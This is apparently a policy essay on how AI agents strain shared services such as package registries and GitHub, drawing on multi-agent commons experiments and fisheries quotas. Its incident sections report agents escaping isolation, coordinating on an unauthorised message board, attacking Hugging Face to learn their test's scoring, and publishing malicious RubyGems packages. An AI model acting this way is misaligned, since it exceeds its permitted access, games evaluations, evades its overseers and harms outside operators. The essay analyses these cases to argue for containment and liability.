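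Regulators could respond by auctioning allowances or reserving some for newcomers. They could also require tests only for risky actions, such as publishing packages, so that a small developer whose agent only reads web pages would pay nothing for testing. Exempting every small company would be riskier, because a large deployer could split itself into many small ones.

Private rules can exclude small companies too, as Cloudflare's minimum traffic requirement for its directory may do. A company excluded by a public rule could at least complain to a government.

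### Whether rivals may agree to hold back

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to limit their agents' requests, customers might get worse service and have nowhere else to go. Cartels raise prices in a similar way, by giving each member a quota. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence.

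Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and under the Clayton Act private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Even a small chance of losing such a case may therefore deter companies from cooperating. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer from suing.

Several kinds of common rule avoid most of the antitrust problem. An operator that limits traffic to its own servers doesn't need an agreement between rival developers. A government can impose a cap by law, and American companies can generally lobby for one together without breaking antitrust law. Sharing information about threats is also safer than agreeing on limits. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise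 antitrust concerns. Companies that pool their monitoring could send raw data to an independent body and receive only warnings back, so they wouldn't learn one another's prices or plans.

The objection is therefore most serious for caps that developers set among themselves, which are also closest to Ostrom's model. A law could permit such agreements under public supervision, but developers would then depend on the government for rules they had hoped to make themselves.

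## Whether safe agents add up to a safe system

The case for relying on developers is that a few of them may be able to change how most agents behave. If nearly all prominent agents run on three families of models, the three companies behind them can do this by changing how they train their models. They could train a model to wait when a server is overloaded, to reuse a page it has already fetched, and to download one version of a package instead of all of them. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 20 requests a minute to a package registry that can handle 10,000. The total is 20,000, and the registry fails. If the companies behind 800 of those agents train them to send only five, the total falls to 8,000, which the registry can handle even though the other 200 agents haven't changed.

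Model companies can also notice things that an operator can't. A deployer that opens 1,000 accounts at a registry may still run all its agents through one account with the model company, which could spot the pattern and cut the deployer off everywhere at once. A large model company also has a motive to do this. In the earlier example, a batch was worth $1 to its sender and cost each of 100 deployers 5 cents. If one model company supplied 40 of those deployers, its customers would lose $2 for every $1 that one of them made.

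Some alignment researchers argue more generally that groups of AI agents face much the same coordination problems as groups of people. If each agent reliably does what its user wants, the users can still strike deals, pass laws and sue one another. On this view, making agents trustworthy would come first, because shared rules help little if agents evade them.

Some experiments are encouraging. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents built on large language models (LLMs) tended to cooperate in dividing network capacity, at least when their prompts covered several rounds and left room for everyone to gain. They also cooperated in a simulated market, but cooperation between sellers amounts to collusion. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents had to earn energy by doing jobs. Halving the number of jobs did not cause a collapse, and agents rarely gave up their own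 earnings to sabotage a rival, though some gave rivals self-serving advice.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, takes the opposing view that aligned agents "do not simply add up to a cooperative society". It reports no experiments of its own. Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers do. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of agents, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers may do more than they publish, but others cannot count on that.

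### One careful population among greedy ones

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) examines what one responsible population can achieve when it shares a resource with several greedy ones. Members of the responsible population use either a little or a lot of the resource, and gradually switch to whichever has the higher payoff. Their leaders set a policy that can give low use the higher payoff when the resource is scarce. In the greedy populations, high use always has the higher payoff, so everyone ends up using a lot.

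Let x be the share of the responsible population that uses little. The resource recovers at a rate θ if all of them do, and they deplete it at a rate α if none of them do. If the greedy populations together extract A, the resource grows only when

θx − α(1 − x) > A

Since x cannot exceed 1, the left side cannot exceed θ. If A is greater than θ, the resource collapses whatever the responsible population does.

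Suppose the restoration rate θ is 1 and each greedy population extracts 0.25. Five of them extract 1.25, and the resource collapses. Three extract 0.75, and the outcome depends on the responsible population's policy. With α at 0.4, the value in Vahmian and Paarporn's numerical examples, the responsible population has to make up for its neighbours as follows:

| Greedy populations | Their total extraction | Share of the responsible population that must use little |
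|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.25 | Not possible |

The policy also works under a narrower range of conditions when there are more greedy populations. Suppose that when the resource is nearly gone, a member gains one unit by using little while others use a lot. With one greedy population, the resource can survive even if a member loses up to 1.15 units by using little when others are restrained too. With three, it survives only if that loss is at most 0.22 units.

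In the paper's model, the leaders of greedy populations choose how much to extract, and a ruined resource is worth nothing to them. More hopefully, the paper also finds that the resource can survive any number of greedy populations if the responsible population's policy rewards restraint even when others are restrained. In one example, the resource settles at about 28% of its maximum. Without that reward, it dwindles towards zero as greedy populations are added.

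However, Vahmian and Paarporn get this result by ruling out choices that would destroy the resource. Without that restriction, collapse can also be stable. If six greedy populations each extract 0.25 and one stops, the other five still extract 1.25, so no population gains by stopping alone. The leaders in the model can also see how much everyone else takes, which deployers on the open internet generally can't.

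The model probably also overstates how much careful developers can help, because its responsible population can restore the resource. An agent that sends fewer requests frees only the capacity it would have used. If careless agents send 12,000 requests a minute to a registry that can handle 10,000, the registry fails even if careful agents send none. Developers who pay for servers or repair faulty packages come closer to restoring the resource.

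### When users copy whatever works

A company that trains its agents to hold back may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this pressure with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to design a strategy that was either collective ("altruistic", for example) or selfish ("self-interested"), and then to turn it into code. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of game, model and attitude, which came to 9,216 across the three games.

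Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the round before:

- In the public goods game, a player can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, at least half the players must give up one unit, or everyone misses a benefit worth two.
- In the common pool game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows. If they all take a lot from a full stock, it is gone for good.

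The simulation then gave 512 users different combinations of model and attitude. After each set of games, every user looked at another user's results and was more likely to copy that user's combination if it had earned more. A few users switched at random. The following results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 such generations, across 100 runs:

| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
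|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare efficiency is 0% when the players' total payoff is the lowest the game allows and 100% when it is the highest. In the public goods game, each player earns one unit a round if nobody contributes and two if everybody does, so at 65% efficiency players average 1.65 units a round, and at 4% they average 1.04.

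Group size matters partly because a contributor gets back less in a large group. Each unit contributed is doubled and shared equally, so in a group of four the contributor gets back half a unit and loses half. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back 0.03 units and loses 0.97. Users with collective agents are also less likely to end up together in a large group. If half of all users have such agents, one in 16 groups of four consists only of these users. According to Willis and colleagues, some cooperation survives in the public goods and common pool games because these groups earn a lot and others copy them. For a group of 64, the chance of having only such users is about one in 18 billion billion, and a public registry has far more than 64 users.

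The experiment gives the developer-safety view some support, because the models differed a great deal. When whole groups of agents were selfish, Gemini agents still did well in the public goods game, while GPT agents earned nearly the lowest total possible. But in the common pool game, groups of 64 Gemini agents reached only 50% efficiency even when all of them had collective instructions. In large groups, imitation also favoured selfish GPT agents over the model that was kindest to the others, and the GPT agents ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

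Real users would switch less freely, since the simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty. The models were also small and set to low reasoning effort. Most importantly, Willis and colleagues did not test whether training for restraint, or default instructions to consider others, would change the outcome. The developer-safety view proposes these measures, so the result suggests a risk in leaving the choice to users but does not refute that view. *CoopEval* (2026) warns that prompts and fine-tuning for cooperative behaviour may not hold up under real incentives or as models become more capable, and instead studies mechanisms that change the game the agents play.

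### When every agent runs on the same model

Even a single developer's agents can ruin a resource they share. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, put groups of identical agents in charge of a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the rest failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Starting with altruistic agents does not always help. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), altruistic groups did best when the resource regrew slowly, but with several models, groups in that setting collapsed early regardless of their starting attitude.

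The problem persists in newer models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each test, four copies of one model shared a store of electricity for 24 rounds, and each agent had to keep its own electricity supply running. The prompt included an explanation that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the store. The agents could not communicate.

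After using their own power, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the store. It refilled by a rule borrowed from fishery economics, fastest when half full. The researchers varied that fastest refill and measured how far the store fell, on average, below its most productive level:

| Fastest refill per round | Average shortfall, lowest to highest of the three models |
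|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% to 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% to 57.6% |

Even under scarcity, the agents could have avoided depleting the store by cutting some of their demand or adding spare daytime power. Yet at the lowest refill rate, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They bore the consequences themselves, since at least 93% of the backup power they needed came in the second half of the run.

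Selfishness alone does not explain the result. In the researchers' calculations, a selfish agent that values each round 5% less than the one before preserves the store, while one that values it 10% less drains it. The first agent values electricity ten rounds ahead at 60% of its present value, and the second at only 35%. The models behaved more like the second agent. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's.

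These 180 runs are strong evidence against testing agents only one at a time, because no single request looked harmful. They are weaker evidence against relying on developers, because a developer that tested its agents in groups could find this fault and train its model to plan further ahead. But planning ahead is less useful when agents from different developers share a store, because one developer's agents may take whatever another's leave. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test such mixed groups.

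Restraint can also depend on an agent's position. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, so the four could together take $60 a round from a full pool without shrinking it. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent that took an extra $3 gained a quarter of a point, but the group lost two points.

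Borah then made one agent more powerful. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" could also take everything left, and in a final version the king could lie to the others about the pool's size. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie, compared with four equal agents.

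GPT-5's pool, for example, survived every run among equals and every run with a boss, but none with a king. GPT-4o-mini's pool collapsed in the first round of every run with a king, even though the model had correctly answered every question about how much an agent could safely take. A model can show restraint as king, though. GPT-4o did, and its pool survived all five runs.

A deployer with 1,000 accounts has something like absolute power over a small registry. A developer that has tested its agents only among others with equal power would not know how they behave with that much power.

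### Whether agents keep one another in check

If agents punished one another for taking too much, as the users in Ostrom's cases did, a few restrained ones might discipline the rest without help from an operator or government. But punishing takes effort or resources, so each agent may leave it to others.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested agents in a public goods game. In each round, agents received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional models sustained contributions of 69% to 94%, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed 27% to 63%. Some reasoning models explicitly reasoned their way to free riding.

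*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared agents with people in a similar game for four players. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. One likely reason is that agents that contributed more were also punished more.

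Restrained agents probably can't be relied on to police other developers' agents. Outside enforcement seems more promising, since fines from a separate program reduced collusion in the *Institutional AI* experiment. That experiment used a different game, so the comparison is rough.

### Agents from different developers

Few experiments mix models from different companies, though this is the situation on shared infrastructure. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* comes closest to showing how a well-behaved model acts in mixed company. The company ran five simulated towns with ten agents each, which had to earn energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but agents were able to commit them. Four towns used one model each and the fifth used a mixture:

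| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising after 15 days |
| Mixture | 352 | Seven agents died |

Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but did commit some in the mixed one. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that a safe agent can pick up bad habits from the agents around it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The figures come from one run of each town, although the company says its other runs followed the same pattern. The company also does not claim to have shown what caused the change. The Claude agents may have been copying others, defending themselves or running short of energy.

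*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* tested a mixture more directly, with seven agents competing for a service that could handle between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on small language models from three families. Mixing models and letting agents learn from experience made overload more common when the service could handle fewer than about half the agents, and cut it almost to zero when there was plenty of capacity. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and the agents did little more than predict how many others would try to use the service. The results are therefore better evidence about how capacity affects crowding than about what developers can train.

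Agents can also waste a shared resource by underusing it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence about the services they could use, but so many chose the same ones that some capacity went unused. Telling them how many other agents were competing did not solve this. Suppose 100 agents choose between two services that can each handle 50. If all 100 pick the same one, only 50 get served, whereas about 96 get served on average if each agent tosses a coin. Developers could train their agents to choose at random, but the right odds depend on what other developers' agents do.

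### What an experiment with mixed developers would have to show

Games like these simplify a great deal. Real agents do many kinds of work, and the software they run in may limit their requests whatever the model decides. Operators can block agents, and people may step in when something breaks. On the other hand, a game has a fixed number of players, while a deployer can copy an agent a thousand times. The resource games also cover only harm that adds up, not harm such as a single poisoned package that spreads to everyone.

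Behaviour in games may still carry over to real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links the two for teams of agents doing scientific work. But these agents share a task, unlike agents whose deployers compete for a registry's capacity.

One of that study's games is a good starting point for a test because players can punish only members of their own group, much as a developer can correct only its own agents. Ten players in two groups draw on a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to ten. The remaining units triple in value, and all ten players share them equally. Each player earns ten if everyone takes ten, and 30 if nobody takes any.

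A more decisive test would replace the pool with a working copy of a package registry and use agents from several developers, each doing real tasks for a different deployer. Researchers would vary the share of agents trained for restraint from none to all, and hold the registry's capacity and the number of agents constant. They would run each mixture with and without the operator's own limits. They would count completed tasks as well as outages, because agents that never send a request would cause no outages but also complete no tasks.

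The agents and their deployers would also have to be free to respond to one another. In the example of 1,000 agents, training 800 of them for restraint cut traffic to 8,000 requests a minute, but only if nobody else reacted. If the other 200 noticed the spare capacity and doubled their requests to 40 each, traffic would rise to 12,000 and the registry would fail again. It would also fail if the deployers of 200 restrained agents switched to a less restrained model, which would raise traffic to 11,000. If traffic stayed near 8,000 over many rounds, that would be strong evidence that a few careful companies can prevent overload. Adding one agent that tries to publish a poisoned package would test a harder case, because the other agents' restraint may not help.

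Operators could get some evidence sooner from their own logs. For example, when a large model company makes its agents send fewer requests, a registry that can identify those agents could check whether traffic from other developers' agents rises to fill the gap.

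## What recent overloads and break-ins show

GitHub's outages in 2026 are the best-documented recent case of a shared service having trouble keeping up as agents multiply, because GitHub has published a good deal about its traffic. Several of those outages, however, were unrelated to agents. The year's break-ins are easier to trace, since most began in a developer's own tests. For each incident, it is useful to ask who caused the harm, who bore it and who could have prevented it.

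### What agents have added to GitHub's load

In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said that the site had received 1 billion commits (saved changes to a project's code) in all of 2025 and was now receiving 275 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that rate held for a year, the total would be about 14 times that of 2025.

GitHub's annual report gives very different figures. It counts 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The earlier total means GitHub was already receiving an average of 248 million commits a week before the surge that Daigle described. His two figures may therefore count different things, and the 14-fold rise is probably too high.

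EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds a monthly figure from GitHub's engineers, and GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, has given others:

| Source of the figures | Earlier commits | Later commits | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daigle | 1 billion in 2025, or 19 million a week | 275 million a week in spring 2026 | 14 times, if both figures count the same thing |
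| Fedorov | 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 | 2.9 billion a month in August 2026 | 2.1 times in four months |
| GitHub's annual report | 12.9 billion in the year to September 2025 | 34.3 billion in the year to September 2026 | 2.7 times in a year |
| GitHub's engineers | No figure given for September 2025 | 7.38 billion in September 2026 | More than 5 times in a year |

None of these figures separates agents' commits from people's, but GitHub does make that distinction for pull requests, which are proposals to add a change to a project. EconoTimes reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and that their share rose from 17% to more than 40%. That implies about 108 million pull requests in total in March and at most 275 million in September, so agents account for more than half of the growth.

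Their true share may be higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. But people would have written some of these pull requests themselves without agents, so not all of the agents' work is extra load. GitHub has not attributed the growth to any one cause.

### GitHub's outages

On 9 February 2026, GitHub worked badly for about 2 hours and 43 minutes. Many people could not load pages, upload code or run automated tests. The monthly report from GitHub (2026) gives the cause as a change that GitHub itself had made to the way it stores users' settings. Fedorov's longer account on GitHub's blog describes how that change combined with several other sources of load:

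1. In early February, two popular apps that use GitHub's servers released updates that accidentally increased their read requests more than tenfold.
2. On Saturday 7 February, GitHub released a new AI model to some customers. It also began to refresh stored user settings every two hours instead of every 12, which can mean six times as many refreshes.
3. On Monday, traffic rose to its usual weekday peak, many people installed the updated apps, and GitHub released another model. Together, these overwhelmed a database that handles log-ins.

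Fedorov does not say that the two apps were agents or that agents used them, so the outage is poor evidence about agents. It is better evidence for access conditions, because GitHub's staff had no switch precise enough to block only the extra traffic. A cap on each app at twice its normal traffic would have stopped about eight-ninths of a tenfold increase.

Other incidents that winter and spring had different causes. On 2 February, security rules that GitHub's computing provider had applied by mistake stopped GitHub from starting the machines that run automated tests. A hidden configuration fault caused another incident on 5 March. On 23 April, a software fault affected 2,092 pull requests and undid some earlier changes. On 27 April, GitHub's search system became overloaded, probably because of an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

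Agents matter more to the overall growth in GitHub's workload. In April, Fedorov wrote for GitHub (2026) that this growth came mainly from the rapid spread of agents in software development since December 2025. GitHub had started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, but by February it had decided to plan for a 30-fold increase. One pull request can set off work in a dozen systems, including storage, search, permissions and notifications, so small inefficiencies in any of them add up as the number of requests grows.

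The outage of 17 August, which lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, fits this explanation best. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Fedorov writes that traffic reached a new peak and a critical component in one data centre failed to keep up. He calls the outage a capacity failure and says no change to code or settings caused it. He also says growth does not excuse it, because GitHub should have added capacity in time.

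When parts of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, returned errors, the software that used them kept retrying, which slowed the recovery. If a service can handle 10,000 requests a minute and receives 12,000, it rejects 2,000. If software retries each of those three times in the next minute, and 12,000 new requests also arrive, the service receives 18,000. GitHub has since decided to limit retries between its own services, which is a form of back-off.

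The August outage harmed GitHub's users around the world, whether or not they used agents. GitHub has also had to pay for more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during 2026. But GitHub also earns money from agents. Constantin (2026) explains in *GitHub Universe* that GitHub's largest customers can now use every Copilot feature and pay for the AI credits they use. A company in this position has reason to add capacity instead of turning agents away, even if its service becomes less reliable for a while.

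GitHub also has more money for the job than almost any other operator, yet its problems continued. Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026) counts eight incidents that affected GitHub's services in October, compared with six in February, though they were not necessarily overloads. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites an outside tracker that put GitHub's uptime at 85.51% over 90 days, so at least one part of the site was down for an average of about three and a half hours a day. The article's headline is a question about why the same AI load had not broken other vendors' services. If they coped with similar growth, GitHub's design is more to blame than the agents.

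### Crawlers and small sites

Small sites have had a similar problem with crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. AI companies use them to gather training data and build search indexes. Crawlers are not agents in the sense used here, but they use the same servers as agents, and the same companies often run both.

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in one month, costing the site more than $5,000. After the site blocked the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify, traffic from file downloads fell by 75%. Drew DeVault, who founded the small code host SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his time each week on AI crawlers and that SourceHut was having dozens of short outages a week. He could not block the crawlers by name because they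 posed as ordinary browsers and came from tens of thousands of internet addresses.

Figures for the whole web come mostly from companies that sell defences against bots. DataDome, one of these companies, counted nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the quarter before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of these requests.

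Most of this traffic is therefore crawling. DataDome separately counts agents that operate a browser, and they made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of an average month's total. But their traffic was 4.7 times August's, partly because Meta released Muse, a personal agent that runs a browser on a cloud server. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as forms, log-ins and payments, and such requests may matter far more to a shop than ordinary page views.

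Cloudflare also sells defences, so its claims need similar care. Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) says that agent traffic has crossed a historic threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But non-human traffic also includes search engines, monitoring tools and attacks that involve no AI. A more specific figure is that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

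DataDome's figures partly support the view that a few careful companies can prevent overload. If Meta halved the requests from its two crawlers, the total DataDome counted would fall by about a quarter. GitHub's published figures don't show any company having that much influence over its load.

### The RubyGems attack

On 11 and 12 May 2026, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the package registry for the programming language Ruby, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). RubyGems stopped new users from registering for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents also ran code on a separate documentation site and tried to steal keys that let software act on a user's behalf, according to Kitts and colleagues, who do not know whether any theft succeeded.

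The apparent purpose was oddly harmless, since the packages collected public information, such as meeting calendars, from the websites of British local councils. Security companies that studied the packages at the time could not work out what the attackers wanted.

Kitts and colleagues attribute the attack to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. The names alone are weak evidence, since anyone can choose them. Stronger evidence is that in June the agents on RubyGems were fetching 49 of the same files as agents in another incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved, though it describes their tasks as benign. RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages.

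OpenAI's reply does not contradict the researchers' main findings. An agent with a harmless task can still use harmful means, and RubyGems had to close registration whatever the agents were looking for. OpenAI could examine the agents' written reasoning to find out whether they understood that they were causing harm, but Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages.

OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the attack. RubyGems could have reduced its scale by limiting how much a new account may publish. With a limit of five packages a day, for example, agents would have needed 200 accounts to publish 2,000 packages in two days. Such a limit helps only if accounts are hard to get. Closing registration worked faster, but it also kept out every honest newcomer. The agents later returned and published five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

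### Break-ins during developers' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI bore some of the harm, but Hugging Face was not involved in the test and could not have made it safer.

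Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

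Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

In all these tests, the developer learned something useful about its model while outsiders bore part of the risk. This is the same externality as in the overload examples, but it comes from work meant to make AI safer. Before releasing a model, developers need to know whether it can break into a computer, but running more of these tests without better containment may put more outsiders at risk.

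### Which tool fits which incident

The four tools would have helped in different places:

| Incident | Main cause | Who bore the harm | Tools that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 9 February | GitHub's change to a setting and a surge from two apps | GitHub's users | Access conditions, such as a limit for each app |
| GitHub, 17 August | Demand from many users grew faster than capacity | GitHub's users | Access conditions, such as limits or charges at peak times |
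| Crawlers on small sites | Bulk downloads by AI companies and by crawlers that hide their origin | Site owners and their visitors | Access conditions for named crawlers, and agent identification for the rest |
| RubyGems, May | One developer's agents | RubyGems and people who wanted to register | Access conditions for publishing, and agent identification |
| Hugging Face, July | One developer's agents during a test | Hugging Face | Liability, and common rules for tests |
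| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Agents that reached real systems during tests | Outside companies | Liability, and common rules for tests |

Access conditions are well suited to managing overload because the operator can see the total traffic and decide what to admit. They do much less against break-ins. Rate limits and charges apply to agents that use a service normally, and an agent that breaks in bypasses them. Requiring signatures would not help much either, because an attacker has no reason to sign its requests.

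Better safety work by developers would have prevented most of the break-ins, which is the strongest evidence so far for relying on it. In the earlier breach example, each of 100 developers had a 1% chance of causing a serious breach in a year. At least four leading developers had incidents in 2026, so 1% was probably far too low for companies like them. If four of the 100 had a 30% chance each and the others still had 1%, the chance of at least one breach would be 91%. Perfect safety at those four companies would reduce it to 62% and cut the expected number of breaches from about 2.2 to about 1. The remaining risk would come from smaller developers, whose incidents may attract less attention, and in practice also from people who deliberately attack with freely available models.

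Developers already had reasons to contain their tests, including their reputations, and still failed, so the incidents don't show that they will take enough care without outside pressure. Liability would give them another reason, and it suits these cases better than it suits overload because each has one known developer that can afford to pay. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack will test part of this argument. A common rule could also require developers to get independent confirmation that a hacking test is cut off from the internet before it starts. The rule would burden every developer similarly, so none would fall behind its rivals by being careful.

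Both tools depend on someone finding out what happened. OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack became public only in September, four months later, and outside researchers did much of the tracing. Kitts and colleagues date the first post on a message board inside OpenAI's systems to 12 May, the day RubyGems closed registration. If OpenAI had noticed these signs and been required to report them promptly, Hugging Face and other operators could have had up to two months' warning.

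## Whether a total limit can be set and kept: fisheries quotas

A cap on what agents may take from a shared service would be new, but governments have capped fish catches for decades. Some fisheries have stayed within their limits, but mackerel catches in the north-east Atlantic have exceeded scientific advice every year since 2010.

### Why open access ruins a fishery

The standard model of a fishery comes from the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, who developed it in the 1950s. Let X be the stock of fish. Each year it grows by

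rX(1 − X/K)

where r is the growth rate of a small stock and K is the largest stock that the sea can support. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and also when the sea is nearly full. It is fastest when the stock is half of K. If E boats fish for the year, they catch

qEX

where q is the share of the stock that one boat catches. The stock stays level when the catch equals the growth. Setting the two equal, as Lindroos does in *One-player game*, gives

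X = K(1 − qE/r)

so more boats mean fewer fish. Suppose that r is 0.5, K is 1,000 tonnes and q is 0.01. Fish sell for $10,000 a tonne, and a boat costs $20,000 a year to run:

| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Revenue ($ thousand) | Cost ($ thousand) | Profit ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 80 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 20 | 600 | 120 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| 25 | 500 | 125 | 1,250 | 500 | 750 |
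| 30 | 400 | 120 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 40 | 200 | 80 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

Total profit is highest with 20 boats, which earn $40,000 each, but those earnings attract newcomers. Once the stock has adjusted, a 21st boat earns $38,000 and costs the other 20 boats $2,000 each, or $40,000 in all, so the newcomer gains while the fishery as a whole loses. Under open access, boats keep arriving until revenue just covers cost, which UiT's *Bioeconomic equilibriums* (2024) calls the open access solution. In this example, that happens at 40 boats, which together catch no more than ten would. One owner's restraint would not help if it only let a competitor take more, as it would according to a text from the University of Leicester.

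### How quotas work

A government can instead set a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that all boats together may take in a year. A TAC of 120 tonnes would keep the stock in the example at 600 tonnes, but it would not stop too many boats from competing for those 120 tonnes. At that stock, each boat can catch six tonnes a year, so 20 boats would take the whole year to reach the TAC and 40 would take half a year. Every owner then wants a faster boat, to catch more before the total runs out. By the early 1990s, this race to fish had cut the Alaskan halibut season to two or three days a year.

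Individual transferable quotas (ITQs) give each owner a share of the TAC to catch at any time in the season or sell to someone else. *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics* traces them back to the argument that Gordon's model supports. New Zealand introduced one of the first national systems in 1986, and it now works as follows:

1. The fisheries minister sets a TAC for each stock, such as the snapper in one area.
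2. The minister subtracts allowances for Māori customary fishing, recreational fishing and fish that die without being landed. The rest is the commercial total.
3. Quota owners hold permanent shares in the stock. Someone with 1% of the shares may catch 1% of that year's commercial total.
4. Owners can sell this yearly right and keep the shares, or sell the shares themselves.
5. Fishers who land more than their rights cover pay a charge, the "deemed value", on the excess.

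New Zealand first issued quotas as fixed tonnages, so the government had to buy some back whenever it wanted to reduce the total catch. In 1990 it switched to percentages of the total. If the total now falls from 1,000 tonnes to 800, the owner of a 1% share may catch eight tonnes instead of ten, and the government owes nothing.

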